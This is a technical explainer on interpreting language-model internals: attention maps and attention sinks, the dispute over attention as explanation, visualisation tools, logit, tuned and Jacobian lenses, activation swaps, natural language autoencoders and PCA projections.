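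Few people would tamper with a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary one. If a synthetic cat image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced resembled those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The resemblance increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

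Activation pictures are safer in one respect because they show values that occurred on a real input. But rotating the residual stream can still change them completely without affecting the model's predictions.

### Looking without a hypothesis

Pictures are still worth making despite these failures, because analysts can test only what they have thought to ask about. Buja and colleagues warn of "missed discovery", in which an analyst does not suspect that the data contain a different structure. They argue that statistics needs open-ended looking because nothing else makes people notice what they did not expect.

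Plotting activations can lead researchers to questions they might not otherwise think to ask. Before Darcet and colleagues mapped the norms of image patches, few people would have had a reason to ask whether a patch of plain background stores information about the whole image. Massive activations also stood out in plots before interventions showed that models depend on them. An average over all coordinates would have hidden both patterns, and a test for some other property could have missed them.

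A picture can be useful for suggesting a hypothesis, even if it doesn't prove it. If experiments later confirm the hypothesis, it doesn't matter that the original picture was ambiguous or had a poor colour scale. Requiring proof from the start would discourage people from following up on odd patterns, and drawing a picture takes far less work than intervening on every neuron. The GPT-J post is useful because it identifies a layer and a visible pattern that others can test.

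The more pictures someone looks at, however, the more accidents they will find. If each of GPT-J's 28 layers had an independent 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by accident, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 76\%$$

Trying several widths, colour scales and selections of neurons raises the chance of finding a pattern by coincidence. A simple precaution is to divide the prompts into two sets before starting. People can explore the first set freely, then write down the pattern they expect and look for it in the second.

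## Attention maps compared with activation pictures

The left side of Sergii's image of Llama-2-7B shows attention maps, and the right side shows other activations. An attention map is a square grid for one attention head, with the tokens of the prompt along both axes. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows the attention weight $a_{ij}$, which is the weight the head gives to position $j$ when computing its output at position $i$.

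### One row of a map

Suppose the prompt is "Why did the" and the head's queries and keys have four entries each. The third row needs the query of "the" and the keys of all three tokens:

$$q_3 = (2, 0, 1, 1), \quad k_1 = (1, 0, 1, 1), \quad k_2 = (0, 3, 1, -1), \quad k_3 = (1, 1, 0, 0)$$

The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing them by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives the scores 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax turns these into weights:

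$$a_{31} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} = 0.67, \qquad a_{32} = 0.09, \qquad a_{33} = 0.24$$

With some plausible numbers for the second row, the whole map is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.30 & 0.70 & \\ 0.67 & 0.09 & 0.24 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first row is always 1 and the upper right is empty because tokens cannot attend to later ones.

An attention map is much easier to read than an activation vector folded into a grid. Both axes are labelled with the words of the text, and neighbouring cells belong to neighbouring words. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and each row adds up to 1, so a weight of 0.67 means the same share in every map without further normalisation. Unlike a folded vector, the map also stays the same if someone rotates the residual stream.

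Because each row sums to 1, the average weight in row $i$ is $1/i$, which is 0.33 in row 3 and 0.01 in row 100. A head that spreads its attention evenly produces a map that is bright at the top left and fades towards the bottom. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −3, −5 and −4 give the same weights as 2, 0 and 1, so a bright cell may mean a good match or just the least bad one.

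### What the map leaves out

The head's addition to the stream at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_O v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The map shows only $a_{ij}$. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) recommends measuring the length of the whole product instead, because a large weight on a short vector moves almost nothing. Here is the row from above with invented lengths:

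| Token | Attention weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Length of what the head moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| did | 0.09 | 6 | 0.54 |
| the | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

"Why" has the brightest cell in the attention map, but the vector contributed by "did" is about eight times as long. A map of these lengths would still be incomplete, because two vectors of equal length can point in opposite directions and cancel.

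Attention maps don't show MLPs, although in GPT-2 small each MLP has about twice as many weights as the attention sublayer next to it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) cites earlier work that located factual associations in GPT models mainly in the MLPs. An attention map also doesn't show whether a later layer uses, ignores or cancels the information a head moves.

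The axis labels can also mislead, because after the first layer a position holds more than its own token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from that name to the position of "a", and the later head seems to link places that do not belong together. An attention map would label that column only "a", so it would not show the information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

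### Attention sinks

In many attention maps, the brightest column belongs to an attention sink, usually the first token. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium and is the most attended token in 76% of head-query pairs.

They blame the softmax. A head that has found nothing relevant must still hand out weights that add up to 1, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. To test this, they added 1 to the denominator, so that the weights can add up to less than 1:

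$$\mathrm{softmax\text{-}1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The change separates the two sets of scores that looked identical before:

| Scores | Weights with softmax | Weights with softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 |
| −3, −5, −4 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.02 |

Kaul and colleagues then trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in this function. The first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with softmax-1, and the models performed equally well. In another model, they let the first ten tokens attend to later tokens too, and a sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

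Attention sinks make the other tokens in a map hard to tell apart. If the first token in a row of 100 receives 0.52 of the attention, the other 99 share 0.48, an average of about 0.005 each. On a linear scale that maps weights from 0 to 1 onto colours numbered 0 to 255, the sink gets colour 133 and an average token gets colour 1. A token with ten times the average weight gets colour 12, which is still nearly black on most dark scales.

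A logarithmic scale makes small weights easier to tell apart. *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, a forum post about a model that answers questions on images, uses one for weights from 0.0001 to 1 and asks whether that range is standard. On this scale the average cell gets colour 107, the stronger one 171 and the sink 237. But a negligible weight of 0.0005 gets colour 44, so the map can make the head look more active than it is.

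Some people delete the attention sink's column and rescale the rest, which can make the map more misleading. A row of 0.98 (the sink), 0.015 and 0.005 becomes 0.75 and 0.25, so a nearly inactive head appears to attend strongly to one token.

Attention sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance and found that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weight at a distance of exactly 100 tokens was 3.7 times the weight at a distance of 5. Their sampling happened to hit the first token at that distance, so they excluded it.

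### Whether sinks and massive activations share a cause

The first token is often both an attention sink and the location of the massive activations. After normalization, these activations make the token's vector almost the same for every text, which gives the attention heads a constant key to attend to.

The timing of massive activations and attention sinks supports a common cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and calls the sinks a downstream consequence of them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations never come after the sink. They come two layers before it in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But it also concludes that which one causes the other depends on the architecture.

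Changes to the architecture or training can affect massive activations without removing attention sinks, and vice versa. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried different norms, which shrank massive activations but left the sinks in place. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports the same result for several other components, such as gates and extra learned keys and values. McClendon and colleagues describe a study in which weakening the training signal through the value vectors also led to fewer massive activations, while the sinks remained. Kaul and colleagues removed the sinks with softmax-1, but large activations remained, and they call the two phenomena unrelated.

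That last claim goes too far. Kaul and colleagues mostly studied coordinates that are large at every token, and they concede that a link is plausible for the extreme values at the first token. In their OrthoAdam experiments, large activations came back with the ordinary softmax, which also suggests a link. The evidence fits a looser connection, in which ordinary models use massive activations to build attention sinks but a model can have either without the other.

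Removing sinks from a finished model has different effects from training a model without them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that eliminating sinks always hurt performance, while moderately weakening them improved it. A model trained with the ordinary softmax has learned to rely on sinks to absorb spare attention.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

People often show a map of attention weights to explain why a model gave an answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the highlighted words are responsible for the answer. They mainly used LSTMs that read a text in both directions, followed by a single attention step that averages the words' vectors before the network classifies the text.

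Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. Kendall's τ is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For film reviews, attention had a τ of about 0.44 with the gradient and 0.34 with the effect of leaving words out. For posts about baseball or hockey, the figures were between 0.06 and 0.21. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, τ with the gradient rose to 0.67 for the reviews and to over 0.75 for the posts. The mismatch therefore seems to arise largely because the LSTM mixes the words before the attention step, which transformers also do, as the Zambian "a" shows.

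Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original map highlights "waste" and the alternative highlights "was", but the model's score is 0.01 with both. Shuffling changed that score by a median of 0.006. Such cases were common, but changing the weights did change the prediction for patients with diabetes, whose records contain a few telling words.

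Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation does not make the first one false.

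They ran four experiments of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that give every word the same weight. On two news tasks, F1 (a score for accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so these tasks hardly need attention and cannot settle anything. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random starts.** They trained eight models that differed only in their seed. For negative diabetes cases the attention weights varied a lot anyway, which makes Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives less surprising.
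- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context, and checked how well it learned the task.

The adversary $a$ minimises the following loss against the original model $b$, where the first term measures how far the predictions differ, the second how far the attention weights $\alpha$ differ, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off:

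$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Such models exist. On film reviews, one reached an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original, with clearly different attention. Its weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text, and most adversaries' weights made poor guides:

| Source of the guide weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
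|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a classifier that had no part in producing them, so they carry some information about which words matter. That does not make them the reason for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what the model did. They agree that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention should be cautious, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

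### The question in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so it produces 144 maps per prompt, whereas the LSTMs produced one. Dangal and Shakya took up the dispute in such models by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which raised the average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B predictions got worse, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

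They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so it may not have happened at longer distances. Pushing all heads the same way is also weak evidence of what any single head's map means. Their second argument does not work. In a test of recalling a name 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. This is what one would expect if attention mattered, because attention falls off more slowly in OPT-1.3B, but they present it as the opposite of what attention would predict.

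Other papers still use attention weights but add a check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the highest attention weights. It then removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention as often no more than a visualisation aid.

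Much of the newer work is about why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention weights through pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. Luger and colleagues used this method on a head that attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits in two. Both the maps and the features suggested that the head does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Attention maps are a good source of guesses about a head, but it took a fairly simple experiment to correct this guess.

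### What four tools actually plot

BertViz is a widely used program for inspecting attention across layers and heads. MAV, which attentionmech released as *OpenMAV* (2025), runs in a terminal and updates as a model generates text. *Llama.MIA* is Sergii's tool for Llama 2, and HeadVis is Anthropic's tool for studying one head across many texts. All four deal with attention, but their colours and bars mean different things.

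| Tool | Picture | What sets the colour or value |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz, head view | Lines between two copies of the text | Hue shows the head, and the strength of a line shows the attention weight |
| MAV | Charts with one value per layer | Attention entropy, and the L2 norm of the MLP activations |
| Llama.MIA | Attention maps for the whole model | Attention weights, with or without some heads switched off |
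| HeadVis | Running text | Each token's largest attention weight |

BertViz comes closest to a plain attention map. Its lines are easy to follow in a short sentence but tangle in a long one, where a grid works better.

MAV gives up the token axes. Entropy measures how widely a row of weights is spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The example row of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 has an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights. The documentation of *MAV* associates low entropy with sharp relationships between tokens, but attention sinks also lower it. A row of 100 tokens with a weight of 0.95 on one token and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 0.43, whether that token is the relevant word or the meaningless first one. Dangal and Shakya found that entropy in OPT-1.3B falls from 3.91 in an early layer to 0.79 near the end. They interpret this as gradual refinement, but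 growing sinks could produce the same curve.

MAV's other chart is an activation picture reduced to one number per layer, so it cannot show which neurons changed.

Llama.MIA can set the output of chosen heads to zero, or of all heads in a layer except one, and then redraw the maps. For the same prompt, maps in earlier layers stay the same, so any change in a later map must come from the missing output. The redrawn maps therefore show which later heads depend on an earlier one, which a single map does not show. A map can change without the answer changing, so the user also has to check the model's predicted words.

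HeadVis colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any token or, after a key press, by the largest weight it receives. Pointing at a token shows where its attention goes. In one poem, "gleam" had a strong colour because an induction head attended from it to the line break after "dream". An induction head usually finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. The poem had no earlier "gleam", and the features showed that this head was matching the vowel sound instead. HeadVis also breaks down what the head copies, so it covers the values that an ordinary attention map leaves out.

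HeadVis has been available since June 2026 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, count more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. In HeadVis, orange lines lead from a token to the earlier tokens it attends to, and grey lines lead to the later tokens that attend to it. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 maps for every prompt, so users can search for heads by measures such as entropy, attention to the previous token or an induction score. These scores find the heads that best fit a known pattern. The induction score, for instance, counts only exact repetitions, so it would miss the match between "gleam" and "dream".

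## Views that translate activations into words, maps or features

Language models usually continue "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo". For Llama-2-7B, a 64 by 64 grid can show the residual stream at the last token after any layer. The grid shows which coordinates are large, and comparing it with a grid for "The capital of France is" shows which ones change with the country. A viewer could not find "Tokyo" in the grid, because the word's score of 5.3 after layer 18 (counting from zero) is the sum of 4,096 products, one per coordinate, which average about 0.0013.

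Other views compute such sums before displaying anything. They convert a vector into words, a point on a map or a list of features, and each conversion loses some of the vector's information.

### The logit lens

The score for "Tokyo" comes from *Llama.MIA*, which uses a method called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A logit is a vocabulary token's score before the softmax. A model normally computes logits only after its last layer, but the logit lens applies the same final steps to the vector $h$ from an earlier layer:

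$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big)$$

Norm is the model's final normalization layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

The documentation of *Llama.MIA* prints the top eight tokens at each position for two layers. These are some of them, with their scores:

| Position | Layer 0 | Layer 18 |
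|---|---|---|
| start marker | Архив 1.3 | Unterscheidung 110, Hinweis 110 |
| capital | férences 0.18 | ization 7.5, ist 6.5, pun 6.4 |
| of | пута 0.44 | France 4.5, flow 4.4 |
| J | archivi 0.25 | ped 3.3, amb 3, ira 3 |
| apan | 昌 0.17 | ese 6.3, eses 4.7 |
| is | пута 0.28 | capital 6.3, Tokyo 5.3, Capital 4.9 |

The printout numbers each position but doesn't show its token. The tokenizer seems to have split "Japan" into two tokens, since "amb" and "ira" could follow a "J", and "ese" turns "Japan" into "Japanese".

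At layer 0, the words are noise. At layer 18, most of them fit the text so far, and "Tokyo" is in second place at the last position. So the vector there already points partly in the direction that the model's output layer maps to "Tokyo". The table leaves out the 17 layers in between, so it doesn't show where this began. It also doesn't show whether the later layers use it. The model is a chat version of Llama-2-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so the original may give different scores.

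The marker's scores of about 110 suggest that the tool leaves out the final norm. Massive activations make the marker's vector much longer than the others, and the norm would have removed this difference in length. Dividing by the root mean square would not change the order of the words at any one position, though the norm's learned scales could. But in a map coloured by these scores, the marker's cells would be by far the brightest, even though their words are meaningless.

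In nostalgebraist's own pictures of a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, the tokens run along the bottom, the layers go up the side, and each cell contains the top word. The colour shows one of three numbers:

- the logit of the top word
- the rank that this layer gives to the model's final prediction
- the KL divergence, which measures how far the layer's probabilities $p_l$ are from the final ones:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_l) = \sum_w p_{\text{final}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{final}}(w)}{p_l(w)}$$

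Ranks show answers that are missing when only the top word is displayed, such as "Tokyo" in second place. nostalgebraist capped the colour scale for KL divergence at 30 because a few very large values made all other differences invisible. If the model's final prediction is certain of one word, a divergence of 30 means that the layer gives that word a probability of about one in ten trillion.

Rotating the whole residual stream completely changes a folded grid but not the lens's words, because the unembedding matrix rotates too. However, the lens depends on all layers using roughly the same directions. If a model rotated its vectors differently after every layer, it could still compute the same predictions, but the lens would show nonsense. As nostalgebraist explains, each layer only adds to the stream, so there is little reason to expect this.

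The lens can also miss information that the activations contain. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", so it must have kept the word in some form, but the lens ranks it low until the very last layers.

### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Two later methods translate the vector before applying the final norm. The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses a matrix $J_l$:

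$$\text{tuned: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h + b_l)\big), \qquad \text{Jacobian: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h)\big)$$

Training sets $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. $J_l$ comes from the model itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute it as

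$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. It shows how much each final coordinate at position $t'$ changes when a coordinate at layer $l$ and position $t$ increases slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over positions and 1,000 texts. Since $t'$ can be later than $t$, the lens shows words that the vector makes more likely at any later point, including the next token.

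A model with two coordinates shows what the matrix corrects. Suppose the unembedding reads "ic" from the first coordinate and "Tokyo" from the second, and an early layer has the vector (2, 0). The logit lens ranks "ic" first. If later layers usually move most of the first coordinate's value to the second, then

$$J_l h = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 \\ 1.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

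and the Jacobian lens ranks "Tokyo" first.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. For a question about the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly skipped the intermediate steps, because it was trained to predict the answer. On six kinds of prompt with a known unstated step, the Jacobian lens showed that step most reliably.

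It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider a strength. That is reasonable if the aim is to find intermediate steps, but either of the other lenses is better for finding when a model reaches its answer.

One viewer shows the top word for each layer and token, and a heatmap below it shows how chosen words rank. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the results reached first place in Claude Opus 4.5 in the order a person would calculate them, with 21 at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

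The lens's words are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and some cells make no sense even in later layers. The 25 or so directions typically active at once account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the vector contains does not appear as words.

### Swapping the words

To test whether the model uses the words in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. Each vocabulary token has a direction in the residual stream, given by its row of $W_UJ_l$. For two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant", put their directions side by side in a matrix $V$. Let $c$ be the pair of numbers that says how much of each direction $h$ contains, and let $\sigma$ swap the two. The edited vector is

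$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new vector contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions stays the same.

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider, ant | 8 | 6 |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish, French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
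| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish, French | in Spanish | in Spanish |

On 50 questions like the one about spiders, the swap produced the answer for the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model goes through the step, and that the swap didn't work only because the direction for "ant" happens to contain some "6".

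A harder test applied the same kind of swap, such as from France to China, to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across four categories of words, including months and animals, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed most often where the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens.

A word can appear in these tables even when the model doesn't depend on it for the task. With the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, but the swap changed only the answer about the author, not the continuation of the text.

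Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work, asked an outside researcher for a public review. The reviewer and two co-workers reproduced many of the results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the matrices. They found the swaps of unspoken steps especially convincing, although swapping the step and swapping the answer worked about equally well in some of their own prompts. The reviewer recommended the lens for suggesting hypotheses but was more doubtful about using it to confirm them.

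An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens poor at predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to reconcile with its design. Neither test covered intermediate steps that the model doesn't output, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The failure therefore doesn't refute the results for larger models, but it makes it risky to assume that the Jacobian lens is better for every model.

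One variant in the GPT-2 experiment kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each matrix and seemed to beat the logit lens on average rank at seven of 11 layers. But it gave only nine different top tokens for 60 prompts, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often near the top of the final prediction, so a lens can get a good average rank by giving them whatever the prompt. The entries that were kept mostly belonged to two coordinates where GPT-2 has massive activations.

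### Decoded words on a heatmap

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a tool that combines decoded words with colour. Its columns are tokens, its rows are layers, and each cell shows the most likely word. To decode early layers, the tool mixes the matrix that turns tokens into vectors with the one that turns vectors into scores. At layer $l$ of $L$ it uses

$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right)W_{in}^\top + \frac{l}{L}\,W_{out}$$

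A quarter of the way up, the mixture is 75% input and 25% output. Mixing the two needs no training, but it changes what a displayed word means from row to row. A dark blue cell near the bottom usually shows that the token the model has just read is still recognisable, while one near the top shows a confident prediction of the next token.

The user can colour the cells by the probability of the displayed word or by the entropy of all the probabilities. Suppose the top word has a probability of 0.5. If one other word has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the remainder is spread evenly over the other 31,999 tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary, the entropy is 5.88. These two cells look very different when coloured by entropy, but the same when coloured by probability. Neither setting shows what the second word is.

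Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by Mistral-7B, which reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the column for the first wrong digit, the probabilities rose one layer later than for the correct digits, and the colours stayed paler. When they decoded what each sublayer had added, an 8 appeared in the MLP's output in the fourth-last layer. They suspect that the model had computed the right digit but failed to pass it on.

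To test this, they replaced the vector's component for the old word with one for 8. With $e_{old}$ and $e_{new}$ as the two words' vectors, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (h \cdot e_{old})\,(e_{new} - e_{old})$$

The model then wrote 432348313, which has the right digits followed by an extra 3. This is limited evidence about what caused the mistake, because writing the vector for "8" into a late layer would probably make the model output "8" whatever the cause. Removing the MLP's 8 from a run with a correct answer would better test whether the model relies on it.

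### Descriptions in sentences

A lens can output only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how they are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the first problem by computing a direction for each of several candidate phrases and comparing each one with the activation. As a check, it swaps in another activation and tests whether the ranking of the same phrases changes.

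Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an activation in several sentences. They use two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the difference between the two:

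$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. They first scale every activation to length 1, so the sentences carry no information about its original length.

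The descriptions can have some connection to what a model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The poem then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

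Many individual statements are false, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were plausible, meaning true of the text that the model was reading. The figure was 28% for names of people and things, and 24% for details.

The training objective allows such errors. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a story about a cat" for every legal text and "a story about a dog" for every French one. The reconstructor can learn this code and return the average activation of each group, which is the best it could do with the correct labels "legal" and "French". Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

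The robustness study tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both parts of an autoencoder learn from descriptions that Claude writes. One autoencoder started from Claude's honest guesses and the other from deliberately false ones.

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
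| false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two reconstruct activations almost equally well, though nearly everything the second one writes is false. This may be partly because Claude quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and the last word is especially useful for reconstruction. Even with honest descriptions, training made the claims less accurate. The study used one small model and little training data, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful while explaining only 61% of the variance, so a good reconstruction score is a poor guide to truth.

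*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges explanations claim by claim and scores them with a second reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. This second reconstructor should have more difficulty reading a private code shared by the verbalizer and the reconstructor it trained with. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tracks how false claims change during training and scores them separately from an explanation's usefulness.

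Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. For the Japan prompt, a reader might take repeated mentions of capital cities seriously but should check a claim that the text mentions Kyoto. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets people try the method on two open models, at layer 41 of Gemma 27B and layer 53 of Llama 70B. Each demonstration covers only one layer, so people can't use it to find where in the model "Tokyo" first appears.

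### Points on a map

A projection turns each activation vector into a point, so that a reader can compare thousands of vectors at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $w_1$ in which the vectors vary most, then the direction $w_2$ at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. Each vector's position on the map is

$$y = (w_1 \cdot h,\ w_2 \cdot h)$$

Points far apart on this map come from vectors that differ, but points close together may also come from very different vectors, because the map leaves out all other directions.

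The directions that PCA drops can matter even if they contain little variation. Suppose three independent coordinates have variances of 100, 50 and 1, and only the third separates legal texts from other texts. PCA to two dimensions keeps the first two coordinates, which hold 99.3% (150/151) of the variance. The legal texts are scattered among the others in the result, although a simple classifier could pick them out using the third coordinate.

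Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo applied PCA to activations from GPT-2 and Llama in their ICLR Blogposts project. They ran about 131,000 tokens of old books through each model. They call the GPT-2 model "GPT-2 Large" but number only 12 layers, which is the depth of GPT-2 small. In both models, the vectors at the first position were much longer than the rest, especially in the middle layers, which matches the findings on massive activations.

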